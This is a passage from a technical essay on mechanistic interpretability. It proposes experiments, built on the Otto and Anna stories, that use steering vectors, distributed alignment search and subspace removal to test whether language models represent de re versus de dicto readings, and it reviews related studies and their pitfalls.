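| Verb ("liked") | 4.26 | 0.52 (not significant) |

At the verb, changing "who" to "what" mattered far more than switching to a construction the direction had never been trained on. The direction does transfer to new constructions, but it also depends on the type of word. An edit to the reading might similarly have a clear effect with unfamiliar cues and a larger one with familiar cues.

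Transfer can also depend on which constructions are used for training and on sentence structure. Boguraev and colleagues found that directions learned from common constructions tended to work better on rarer ones than the reverse. Directions learned from single-clause sentences lost much of their effect partway through two-clause sentences. These results are a reason to train on each kind of cue in the Otto items in turn, and to test cues both before and after the report.

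Testing in another language does not necessarily remove the problem of shared vocabulary. In a later study, *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) learned subspaces for three grammatical phenomena in one language and applied them to others. Across 15 languages and four models, transfer exceeded the controls and was stronger between languages with similar grammar. But the sentences were close translations of each other, so a subspace might have matched words with their translations instead of capturing grammar. For two of the phenomena, they also tested sentences with new possible answers, and transfer largely held up.

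An experimenter could also translate the Otto story into German. This would rule out a subspace tied to English word forms, but not one that stores the meaning of "in Ida's terms", which is the same in both languages. A new kind of cue is therefore a harder test than a new language.

### Is the reading more than a summary of its cues?

A sceptic could object that trying to separate the reading from its cues is confused. The model has only the text to determine which reading applies, so it must compute any internal record of the reading from the cues. The experimenter's "reading variable" would then be a summary of those cues, and removing all their influence would remove the reading too.

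The premise is right, but there are different kinds of summary. A model could store separate facts, such as "Ida's terms apply" and "Anna has never suspected Karl", and use each in its own way to answer questions. Or different cues could all set one state, which later inferences use regardless of which cue set it. The reading-variable hypothesis describes the second kind. The two kinds predict the same results for the cues used to train the subspace, but different results for types of cue it was not trained on.

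Such a cue could work by example. Suppose Emil is the town's baker, but Anna thinks he is the butcher. Before the report about the money, the story mentions that Ida once said of Emil, "Anna believes that the baker is ill." Ida evidently uses her own descriptions when she reports Anna's beliefs, which suggests that "the mayor" means Otto. If Ida says "the butcher" instead, she is using Anna's description, which suggests Karl. Swapping Emil's real and supposed trades in half the items prevents the words "baker" and "butcher" from predicting the reading. Neither version names a suspect or says whose description Ida is using, and without the report about the mayor, neither gives a reason to prefer Otto or Karl.

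An example suggests a reading without forcing it, so these items would need human norming, and the model would have to pass the screening test on them. The experimenter should also fix the subspace before using them, so that the new cue type plays no part in choosing it. If de re donors with the baker example then changed the answer to Otto in recipients with a cue about terms, separate records of the earlier cues could not easily explain that change. If the subspace worked only on the cues used to find it, the sceptic's simpler description would be enough.

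## Steering the reading and testing the inferences that follow

A state counts as the reading variable R only if it affects more than one inference, but most of the tests so far have measured a single answer, the name of Anna's suspect. Steering is a convenient way to test the other inferences, because an experimenter can compute one vector, add it to the model's activations on any story, and then ask several questions.

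### Making the vector

The steering vector is a difference between two averages, taken at the same layer and the same word, such as "mayor":

v = mean of h (de re texts) − mean of h (de dicto texts)

The experimenter should average over the full balanced set of items, because anything that occurs equally often with both readings then cancels out. Take the items with a cue about terms. Let C be +1 if the cue favours Ida's terms and −1 if it favours Anna's, and let S be +1 if Ida is speaking and −1 if Anna is. The report is de re when C and S match, so the product CS is +1 for de re and −1 for de dicto. The average activation for each combination then has the form

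h = m + C·c + S·s + CS·r

where m, c, s and r are fixed vectors. This form covers every way the average could depend on the two facts. Among the de re texts, C is +1 in one half and −1 in the other, and so is S. The same holds among the de dicto texts, so the terms with c and s average to zero:

v = (m + r) − (m − r) = 2r

If the model keeps the two facts in separate directions and never combines them, r is zero and v contains only noise. If Ida spoke in every text, the result would be 2c + 2r, which mixes the reading with the cue.

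Swapping the men's roles also cancels any bias toward the name "Otto" or "Karl", but not a bias toward whoever is really mayor, because the real mayor is always the de re answer.

Published work has used similar balancing. Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026), in *Who Is Left of Whom?*, computed a vector for the part an object plays in a question about relative position. They averaged over two question forms that mention the objects in opposite orders, so that order cancelled out. They also checked whether the individual differences behind the average agreed with one another:

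norm ratio = length of the average difference / average length of the differences

For the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1), the average is (3, 0) and the ratio is about 0.95. For (3, 1) and (−3, 1), the average is (0, 1) and the ratio is about 0.32. In the Otto experiment, each story would contribute one difference, averaged over its balanced versions. A low ratio would mean that the change of reading points in different directions in different stories, so a single vector would summarize it poorly.

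### Where to add it and how strongly

The word "mayor" in the report is a good place to add the vector, provided the cue comes before the report. The question comes after "mayor", so the activation being edited is the same whichever question is asked, and the answers to different questions all test the same edit. If the vector were added at the end of the question instead, the activation being edited would differ between questions.

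As with patching, the best recipient is the version with a neutral sentence in place of the cue. If the model reads that version as de dicto by default, adding v should change the reading to de re. The experimenter can test the opposite direction by subtracting v in texts with a de re cue.

Because v is the full difference between the two averages, a strength α of 1 moves an average de dicto activation exactly to the de re average. Song and colleagues tried strengths of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 on 128 groups of validation scenes. They used the best strength, at the layer they had already chosen, for all their tests on photographs. For the Otto items, the experimenter should choose the layer and strength using only the question about Anna's suspect, on stories set aside for this choice. The answers to the other questions are then predictions, since they played no part in the choice.

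Steering at high strength can change the output whatever the direction. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) used trained directions to steer an OLMo model towards and away from a category of story event labelled "social". At the two highest strengths, a random direction alone reduced the category by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points. The trained directions still moved the result 34 points up and 25 points down relative to the random one at the highest strength. Without the random direction for comparison, an experimenter would have overestimated the downward effect of the trained one.

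### Which answers should change

The table shows the predictions for a story in which Otto is the real mayor and the model's reading before the edit is de dicto. The last two columns describe edits that also change Anna's suspect to Otto but do not change the reading.

| Question | Before the edit | Edit changes the reading | Edit favours the real mayor's name | Edit corrects Anna's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
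| Whom does Anna suspect? | Karl | Otto | Otto | Otto |
| Otto is Petra's uncle. Does it follow that Anna believes Petra's uncle took the money? | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Would Anna say, "The mayor took the money"? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Who is mayor? | Otto | Otto | Otto | Otto |
| Who does Anna think is mayor? | Karl | Karl | Otto | Otto |
| Does Anna believe that someone took the money? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

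The first row is the same for all three edits, so a changed suspect is weak evidence on its own. A vector that makes the real mayor's name more likely after any question would pass that test in every story, including those in which the men swap roles. It would fail when the model is asked who Anna thinks is mayor.

The edit that corrects Anna's mistake is harder to detect. If the model treats Anna as knowing that Otto is mayor, she suspects Otto on either reading, and the substitution also holds. But she would call him "the mayor", so the question about her own words distinguishes this edit from a change of reading. The last question in the table detects a cruder failure, in which the edit makes the model ignore the report.

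The experimenter should ask each question in a separate run, since an earlier answer in the same text could influence the next one. The experimenter should also check whether the answers change in the same stories. Suppose each of the first three answers changes in 60% of stories (an invented figure). All three would change together in about 22% of stories (0.6³) if the changes were independent, but the share could be close to 60% if a single variable produced them. The changes could also coincide because some stories are easier to disrupt, so a story should count as a success only if the other three answers stay the same.

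Experiments should also vary the answer format. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) tested steering vectors with several ways of encoding the same answers and compared them with five random vectors of equal length. The average standardised effect was 4.94 with the original encoding, 5.49 with direct answers and 4.71 with opaque labels, but zero with the original labels reversed. A vector that affected only the meaning of the answer should have worked with reversed labels too. If the Otto experiment used "A" for Otto and "B" for Karl, it should therefore swap the labels in half the items.

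### Changing how a model parses an ambiguous sentence

Experiments on ambiguous grammar come close to this design, because the sentence can stay the same while an edit changes its reading. Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, used sentences with one word missing, such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog … falling". "Was" fits if the woman saw the boy while the dog fell, and "were" fits if both the boy and the dog fell.

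Tucker and colleagues trained probes to recover a sentence's grammatical structure from BERT's activations. They then adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe detected the structure they wanted, and let the model continue with the adjusted activations. They used 243 sentences of one type and 60 of another, such as "When the dog scratched the vet … ran", where the missing word could be "immediately" or "she".

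Edits based on the best probe, which predicted how far apart two words are in the grammatical tree, shifted the model's predictions for the missing word in the right direction. In the first set, editing layers 4 to 21 toward the plural structure made plural verbs significantly more likely than editing them toward the singular structure did. Edits based on a probe that predicted each word's depth in the tree had no consistent effect, although that probe also performed well on ordinary sentences.

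Tucker and colleagues also edited the activations of a version of BERT trained to answer questions. One of the 336 sentences was "The girl saw the boy with the telescope", followed by "Who had the telescope?" The probe detected the intended structure in the edited activations, but the answers changed little and inconsistently. They depended more on which layer was edited than on which structure was intended. Tucker and colleagues suggest that this model may not use the structure the probes detect, perhaps because training on questions had changed how it works.

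In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) found a similar gap in left-to-right models. They studied garden-path sentences, which at first seem to have one structure but turn out to have another. For example, in "After the politician signed the bill", the bill is what the politician signed if a comma comes next, but the subject of a new clause if "was" comes next.

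Hanna and Mueller used sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. In Pythia-70m, a very small model, some features detected subjects and others detected objects. The researchers switched on the subject features at "bill", switched off the object features, and adjusted features that mark the end of a clause. This reversed the model's usual preference for the comma. Changing the same number of random features had no effect.

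Before any edit, features for both readings were active at once. A model might likewise give some weight to both the de re and the de dicto reading, in which case steering would change their relative weights rather than switch the model entirely from one reading to the other.

Hanna and Mueller then asked the models questions about complete sentences. After "The boy fed the chicken smiled", the right answer to "Did the boy feed the chicken?" is no, because someone fed the boy the chicken. Pythia always scored 50%, but Gemma-2-2b, a larger model, answered 83% of questions correctly for one sentence type and 71% for another. The features that influenced these answers barely overlapped with those that had influenced its next-word predictions (0% and 0.2%), and changing the next-word features hardly affected its accuracy on the questions. Many of the most influential features simply favoured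 "Yes" or "No", including some that respond to phrases such as "Of course".

A steering vector for the Otto story could therefore change how the model continues a text without changing its answers to questions. The experimenter can test this by having the model complete a sentence such as "Anna has asked the police to question" and comparing the probabilities of the two names. If the continuation changes but the answer to "Whom does Anna suspect?" does not, the model may represent the reading without using it to answer questions.

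### Steering answers about beliefs

Steering can change what models answer about beliefs. Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, used stories from a test called BigToM. In one, Noor fills a jug with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap or misses it, depending on the version, and the model must work out what Noor believes.

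The steering vector is the average difference in activations between paired completions to the same story, such as a true belief and a false one. It was added at every token after the prompt. The table shows the accuracy of Llama-2-13B-chat before and after steering. The vector came from the first task only.

| Task | Noor sees the swap | Noor misses the swap | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
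| Infer a belief from what Noor saw | 84% → 97% | 56% → 94% | 47% → 91% |
| Predict an action | 78% → 80% | 51% → 71% | 38% → 54% |
| Infer a belief from an action | 72% → 97% | 48% → 94% | 31% → 87% |

The transfer to the other two tasks is impressive, but the vector may not be specific to beliefs. It also improved accuracy on control stories in which the event makes no difference, such as a musician starting to play while Noor makes the coffee. Bortoletto and colleagues take this as a sign that steering does no harm, but we would also expect this improvement if the vector made the models better at picking the right answer in general.

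A de re minus de dicto vector avoids this problem because the answers on both sides are right in their contexts. Adding it to a text with a de dicto cue should make the model give the wrong answers that would be right on the de re reading.

### Changing the facts and the description separately

Song and colleagues' questions about position have two parts that an experimenter can change independently. In "Is the red circle to the left or right of the blue square?", the circle is the target and the square is the reference point. The answer reverses if the experimenter swaps the two objects in the scene, or leaves the scene alone and asks where the square is relative to the circle.

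They studied three models that process both images and text, along with the text-only language models those were built on. To isolate an object's position, they took the activation at its name and subtracted the average for objects of the same colour and shape. They then averaged the results for each position. Adding the difference between two positions' averages made the models answer as if the objects had changed places. At the best layers, this worked in 75 to 94% of cases with images and 46 to 65% in the text-only models. Random directions of the same length had much weaker effects.

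The vector for an object's role came from comparing the same object as target and as reference point. Pushing both objects towards the wrong role reduced the models' preference for the right answer more than pushing them in random directions did. Pushing them towards the right role helped on photographs, although the vector came from simple drawings and descriptions of those drawings. In all nine combinations of model and input, the model more often answered correctly both before and after the two objects swapped roles in the question. For Pixtral with text descriptions, this rate rose from 57.8% to 65.7%.

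*Frege in the (Residual) Stream* (Paperno, 2026), a talk on this work, connects it to Gottlob Frege's distinction between reference and sense. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but present it differently. Paperno treats position as a property of the referent and the target or reference role as part of the sense. The parallel with de re and de dicto is suggestive but loose, because everyone involved would call the circle "the red circle", and its role depends on the question rather than on whose description is used.

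The design does carry over to the Otto story. Besides the vector for the reading, the experimenter can compute one for the facts, by comparing texts in which Otto is mayor and Anna thinks Karl is with texts in which the men's roles are reversed. The second vector belongs at the end of the sentences that introduce the men. The predictions for a de dicto text are:

| Edit | Whom does Anna suspect? | Who is mayor? |
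|---|---|---|
| None | Karl | Otto |
| Change the reading | Otto | Otto |
| Exchange the men's roles | Otto | Karl |
| Both | Karl | Karl |

The last row is the strictest test, because two edits that each change the suspect to Otto should cancel out when combined. A vector that only favoured one man's name would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

### When steering does no better than chance

Even a carefully built vector may do little better than a random one. Steele and colleagues tried steering on their texts about paintings, adding a vector computed as painting minus reality at the final mention of the object. With this vector, Qwen2.5-3B gave the painting's colour in 48% of cases. With 20 random directions of the same length, the rate ranged from 16% to 58% and averaged 40%.

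Steele and colleagues searched for the best strength separately for each random direction, as they had for the real one. This makes the comparison fair, because a random direction can look quite good after a search for its best setting. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a similar search over layers, strengths and positions as the reason its vectors beat random ones by only 0.19 to 1.29 points on one benchmark.

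The number of random directions limits how strong the evidence can be. If b out of n random directions do at least as well as the real one, the p-value is

p = (b + 1) / (n + 1)

A vector that beats all 20 random directions has p = 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 is close to the minimum for the usual 5% threshold. *CogBias* (2026) used 100 random directions in a study of steering against cognitive biases. In all eight combinations of direction and model, the learned direction was statistically indistinguishable from the random ones. Steering reduced bias, but apparently by disturbing the models rather than targeting the bias.

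Random directions are also a fairly easy comparison, since most of them have little to do with how the model's activations normally vary. *SteerCheck* (2026) adds two harder ones. One consists of random directions within the eight dimensions along which the activations vary most. The other keeps the differences from the real experiment but randomises their signs. For n stories with differences d₁ to dₙ, it is

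v(shuffled) = (1/n) Σ εᵢ dᵢ

where each εᵢ is +1 or −1 at random. In the Otto experiment, this would mix up which side of each pair counts as de re while keeping the same stories and cues. The experimenter would rescale the result to the length of v. If v did no better than these shuffled vectors, its effect would not depend on the reading. With few stories, a shuffled vector can by chance resemble the real one, which makes the comparison less informative.

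A failed steering vector would not show that the model lacks a reading variable. Steele and colleagues' steering failed at the same layer where swapping subspaces learned by DAS controlled the colour almost completely. If v fails, the experimenter can therefore ask the model the same six questions after a DAS swap.

### When the answer changes but the conclusion does not

DAS has its own weakness here, because it learns from particular answers. A subspace trained on "Whom does Anna suspect?" may control only that answer. Steele and colleagues found an example when they compared the colour a model reports with a conclusion it draws from the colour. Their texts gave an object's colour and a rule that gives blue and green objects to one person and red and brown objects to another. They trained one subspace to change the reported colour and another to change who gets the object, then measured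 the effect of each on both answers.

| Model | Subspace trained on | Reported colour changes | Person who gets the object changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Colour | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Person | 32% | 100% |
| Falcon3-3B | Colour | 100% | 49% |
| Falcon3-3B | Person | 29% | 100% |

After the colour edit, Qwen reported the new colour every time but still sent the object to the person who matched the old one. In Falcon3, the colour edit also changed the conclusion in about half of cases, so the separation was less clean. In both models, the two subspaces point in largely different directions. The results come from one training run per subspace and one sorting rule. A third model, Pythia-2.8b, could not apply the rule, so its results were uninterpretable.

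In the Otto story, a model with the same split would answer "Otto" in every new story after an edit trained on the suspect question. But it would still deny that Anna believes Petra's uncle took the money, and still predict that she will say, "The mayor took the money." Such an edit would change the reported suspect without changing the reading, and researchers who asked only about the suspect would mistake it for R.

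This result would count against that subspace, though not necessarily against a reading variable elsewhere in the model. Steele and colleagues suggest that reporting the colour and applying the rule use different features of the same stored colour. R could similarly be a single state at "mayor" that the model reads differently for each question, in which case a subspace learned at the end of one question would miss it.

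To look for a shared state, the experimenter can train a subspace at "mayor" on two of the inferences, such as the suspect and the substitution, and test it on the third, Anna's own words. Training on all three would be less informative, because DAS could combine three unrelated subspaces into one. If the answer about her own words also changes, and the three control answers stay the same, a single reading variable becomes much more plausible. If that answer changes in about half the stories, as the conclusion did in Falcon3, the inferences probably share part of their mechanism, and the two-valued R of the causal model is too simple.

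## Whether a successful intervention shows a variable the model uses

Suppose an experiment on the Otto stories has passed every control so far. Using DAS, the experimenter has found a subspace at "mayor" where a swap changes all three inferences, even with unfamiliar names and cues, while the control answers stay the same. The conclusion that the model represents the reading there still rests on five premises:

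1. The swap works through a route that the model also uses when nobody edits it.
2. The search would not have found an equally good subspace in a model without a reading variable.
3. The edited activations are ordinary enough for the model's response to show how it normally works.
4. The swap counts as setting R to de re, and as nothing else.
5. A state that plays this part in the model represents the reading.

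### A direction that only the patch makes active

A swap can create the route it seems to reveal. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network small enough to check by hand. It turns an input x into three hidden numbers and combines them into an output:

h = (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x)

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The number h₁ varies with the input, but the output ignores it, so Makelov and colleagues call it disconnected. They call h₂ dormant, because it would affect the output if it changed but is always 0. Only h₃ carries the input to the output. Now let the recipient's input be 1 and the donor's 5:

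| Swap | Hidden numbers afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last swap produces the donor's output without changing h₃. Because the direction mixes h₁ and h₂, the difference in h₁ between the two runs also changes h₂, which no input changes. In the Otto stories, the disconnected part could be a trace of the cue that later layers do not use, and the dormant part could be a direction that raises the probability of the real mayor's name.

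Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small, using sentences like those in Zhang and Nanda's study, in which John gives something to Mary and the model must supply her name. They used DAS to find a direction that records which name came first, once in the residual stream after one layer and once inside that layer's small network, which processes each token separately. This network has 3,072 hidden values but outputs only 768, so at least 2,304 of its directions are disconnected. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name. A 100% reduction removes the preference, and a larger one reverses it.

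| Swap | Inside the small network | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

(No direction in the residual stream is disconnected from everything later, so there they removed the part that three important attention heads cannot read.)

In the small network, most of the effect depended on the disconnected part, and swapping the whole activation slightly strengthened the right answer. DAS found a direction with an even stronger effect after the researchers replaced the network's weights with random numbers. The direction in the residual stream passed the same checks. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend searching the residual stream, which every update to a token passes through, and looking for evidence beyond changed outputs.

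### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues call the direction inside the small network an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that activations naturally vary along directions that later layers ignore, so a genuine representation can have a disconnected part too. Their counterexample is h₃ in the toy network. Removing its disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a swap along that vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8. The test would therefore reject h₃, the one direction that everyone considers faithful.

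This counterexample depends on the vector's length. A subspace swap uses directions of length 1, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of about 0.45. Rescaled to length 1, it moves the hidden numbers to (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 5. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to strengthen their objection, but it removes the problem. The test still fails, however, because the illusory direction also gives 5 after the same rescaling. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that with different axes for the hidden layer, the illusory direction takes over the role of h₃. The distinction therefore depends on treating the network's own units as meaningful.

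Wu and colleagues and Makelov and colleagues report similar numbers for GPT-2 but interpret them differently. Intervening on the direction inside the small network changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases. Wu and colleagues regard this as a failure to find anything. They note that if the probability of the right name fell from 50.5% to 50.25%, the measure would show a reduction of about 50% even though the prediction stayed the same. Makelov and colleagues argue that the effect still matters, because three components with effects of this size would together change the answer.

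### When a part does more than the whole

Comparing the effect of a swap along a learned direction with the effect of swapping the whole activation exposed the problem in GPT-2. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) turns this comparison into a general check. Suppose each activation consists of two numbers, the donor's activation differs from the recipient's by (1, 0), and the effect on the answer is the sum of the changes in the two numbers. Swapping the whole activation then has an effect of 1. Swapping only along the direction (0.92, 0.38) changes the activation by about (0.85, 0.35), for an effect of about 1.2. The extra effect comes from changing the second number, which is the same in both texts.

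The usual DAS training rewards larger effects, so it tends to find directions that have a larger effect than the whole vector. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested 18,221 combinations of layer and text position in six small models. The DAS direction had a significantly larger effect than the whole vector at 16,489 of them. At 4,300, the direction had an effect although the whole vector had no significant positive effect, either alone or in combination with another part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small. When they trained the directions to match the whole vector's effect instead, most of the excess disappeared.

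They advise measuring the whole vector's effect at the same site and attributing any additional effect to the training. If the whole vector has no effect, the effect of a learned intervention is not evidence that the model uses the site. This applies to the residual stream too, where the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful also had a larger effect than the whole activation (140.7% versus 123.6%).

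When the Otto experiment compares the whole vector with the learned subspace, the donor and recipient should share a story, because a whole vector from another story can also carry over that story's names. If the whole vector at "mayor" gave a recovery of 0.30 and the learned subspace gave 0.90 (both figures are invented), the experimenter could attribute a recovery of at most 0.30 to the model.

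### How much freedom the search has

DAS can only swap linear subspaces. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) removed this restriction, letting the experimenter transform an activation with any reversible function, swap part of the result and transform it back. They proved that under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that performs the task. The main assumptions are that every layer keeps different inputs distinct and can lead to every possible output. The function can then, in effect, map each activation to the text that produced it and assign whatever values the algorithm needs.

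The Otto stories show how this could falsely suggest a reading variable. Suppose a model stores only the two facts behind the steering vector: C, whose terms the cue favours, and S, who is speaking. Each is +1 for Ida and −1 for Anna. The model computes their product CS, which is +1 for de re, only when it answers a question.

An experimenter could transform (C, S) into (CS, S), which is reversible because C equals CS times S. The de dicto recipient has C = −1 and S = +1, so its transformed values are (−1, +1). Swapping in CS = +1 from a de re donor gives (+1, +1), and transforming back gives C = +1 and S = +1. The model now treats the report as being in Ida's terms and answers "Otto". The swap works for every donor even though the reading variable exists only in the experimenter's function.

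Sutter and colleagues got similar results in practice, using the same kind of sentence as Makelov and colleagues and an algorithm that first works out the order of the names. With a flexible non-linear function, the algorithm fitted untrained Pythia models almost perfectly, even though these models could not do the task. With linear functions, the fit improved roughly as the model learned the task.

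Restricting the search to linear subspaces therefore helps. In the example with C and S, no single direction gives the right result for both kinds of de re donor. But a subspace with two directions can copy both facts at once, which also transfers the donor's reading. Sutter and colleagues found that linear functions sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so linear functions may also learn part of the task. The restriction also assumes the model stores the variable linearly, which may be false.

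Even the flexible functions fitted poorly when the test sentences used names that were absent from training. Testing the Otto subspace on new men and women therefore gives better protection than linearity alone.

### Activations that no text produces

Every input to the toy network gives hidden numbers of the form (x, 0, x). No input can produce the illusory swap's (3, 2, 1) or the faithful swap's (1, 0, 5), so an unusual activation is not enough to discredit a swap. A swap should be judged by whether the unusual part affects the output, as h₂ does and h₁ doesn't. Tanyel and Ayvaz cite a similar distinction by Grant and colleagues (2026), who call a divergence from normal activations harmless if it has no effect on behaviour and pernicious if it activates hidden pathways.

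An edit to R almost inevitably produces unusual activations. If it changes only the reading, the recipient's activation still encodes that Ida is speaking and that the report is in Anna's terms, but it now also encodes a de re reading, and no text produces that combination. Requiring perfectly natural activations would therefore rule out the experiment.

The experimenter can still check how the swap affects later parts of the model. Makelov and colleagues measured how much their small network contributed to a direction that later attention heads use. This contribution differed only slightly between the two orders of names before the swap, but afterwards the difference was large and reversed. If a swap at "mayor" produced signals in later layers that ordinary de re texts never produce, the experimenter should suspect a dormant route.

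Training the swap to reproduce the donor run's next-token probabilities only partly solves the problem. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that it reduced the number of suspicious sites from 4,300 to 3,720.

### What counts as setting the variable

In the dialogue by Jørgensen and colleagues, Sofia could not be proved wrong because she counted an action as the right intervention only if its result matched her prediction. An experimenter would make the same mistake by defining "setting R to de re" as any swap after which the model names the real mayor and the control answers stay the same, because the claim that R controls the suspect would then be true by definition.

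Jørgensen and colleagues prove that no way of matching actions to interventions can meet four appealing requirements without becoming circular. In their view, an experiment can refute a causal model only given assumptions about which actions count as which interventions. Scientists often leave these assumptions implicit in their protocols.

For the Otto experiment, the assumption could be "Replacing these two directions at 'mayor' in layer 15 with their values from a de re text sets R to de re" (the layer and the number of directions are invented). If the experimenter fixes this assumption before the final test, the prediction can fail. If the answer about Anna's own words then stays the same, the experimenter can't explain this by saying that the swap must also have changed something else, unless a separate measurement shows that it did.

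### Whether the state represents the reading

Even a state that the model uses might represent something other than the reading. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the internal state that carries information, from its content, what that information is about. A successful swap identifies a vehicle, but the vehicle's content might be "this description is the speaker's" or something closer to "use the real mayor". Philosophers disagree about what determines content, so swaps alone may not settle which it is.

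The model's errors offer a further test. Millière and Buckner adopt the standard that a state represents something only if it can also misrepresent it. Suppose the model misreads a de dicto text as de re. If the subspace represents the reading, it should contain the de re value for that text, and the answers about the suspect, Petra's uncle and Anna's own words should all fit the de re reading. If the model only made a mistake in naming the suspect, the other two answers should still be right. The stories that the model failed in the screening test could supply such cases without any edit.

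### Removing the subspace from an unedited run

A swap shows that a subspace can change an answer. To find out whether the model's ordinary answers depend on the subspace, the experimenter can remove it from a run without a donor:

h(new) = h − U Uᵀ h

This sets the activation to zero along the chosen directions and leaves the rest alone. In the test mentioned earlier, Steele and colleagues removed their belief and reality routers in this way from two models:

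| Model | Question about | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | Belief | 95.6% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | Reality | 100% | 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Belief | 60% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reality | 77% | 2% |

Removing the wrong router or a random direction had little effect. Removing the right router shifted answers towards the competing colour, so a model asked about Anna's belief tended to give the real colour. General damage would be unlikely to produce such a specific error. Steele and colleagues conclude that the models use the routers in ordinary runs and that the swaps did not create an artificial route.

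The result is strong evidence that the routers matter, but removal doesn't rule out a dormant direction, because setting a direction to zero can activate a dormant part just as a swap can. In the toy network with an input of 5, removing the illusory direction changes the hidden numbers from (5, 0, 5) to (2.5, −2.5, 5), and the output falls to 0, as it does when h₃ is removed.

Finding which parts of the model write to the subspace and which read from it helps show whether the model uses it. Makelov and colleagues compared their residual-stream direction with the one to which the relevant attention heads are most sensitive. The cosine similarity was 0.78, where 1 means the same direction and random directions would give about 0.03. They also found that attention heads already known to signal the order of the names write to the residual-stream direction. For the Otto stories, the experimenter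 would look for heads that bring information from "mayor" to the end of the question and check whether those heads read from the learned subspace.

Steele and colleagues also rely on results that DAS was not trained to produce. For example, a slot learned from beliefs controls answers about reality. The corresponding evidence for R would be that an intervention trained on the other two inferences also changes Anna's own words, together with the pattern of errors described above.

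### What a null result would mean

Suppose instead that the model passes the screening test, but editing any subspace at "mayor" leaves its inferences unchanged. The model may have no reading variable R and work out each answer from separate facts about the cue and the speaker. Or it may settle the reading only when a question requires it. Steele and colleagues note that editing only the colour word would have missed the separation between belief and reality, because the model they studied chooses between the two at the end of the question. The experimenter should therefore repeat the search at the end of the question before concluding that R does not exist.

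The variable could also be spread over several components. Wu and colleagues looked for the order of the names in single attention heads of one GPT-2 layer, and every head scored 0%. The two most important heads together scored less than 20%, but the residual stream after that layer scored 70%. Makelov and colleagues cite evidence that other components sometimes take over the work of a removed one, so removing a component can also produce a misleading null result.

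If the model stores R non-linearly, DAS could fail to find it anywhere in the model. A more flexible method might find it, but could also appear to find R when the model doesn't store it, as the example with C and S shows. The experimenter should apply the same method to an untrained copy of the model and test both on new names and cues. Success in both models would not be evidence that the trained model uses R. Success only in the trained model would be more informative, though the method could still be computing the reading from facts the model stores separately.

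A null result is stronger evidence if the same procedure can find another variable in the same stories. For example, the experimenter could use DAS to look for a variable that encodes which man Anna takes to be mayor, with the same number of directions and training pairs. If DAS finds that variable but not one for the reading, the procedure works on these texts, and a linear reading variable at the tested sites becomes less likely. If it finds neither, the procedure may be failing to detect variables that are there.
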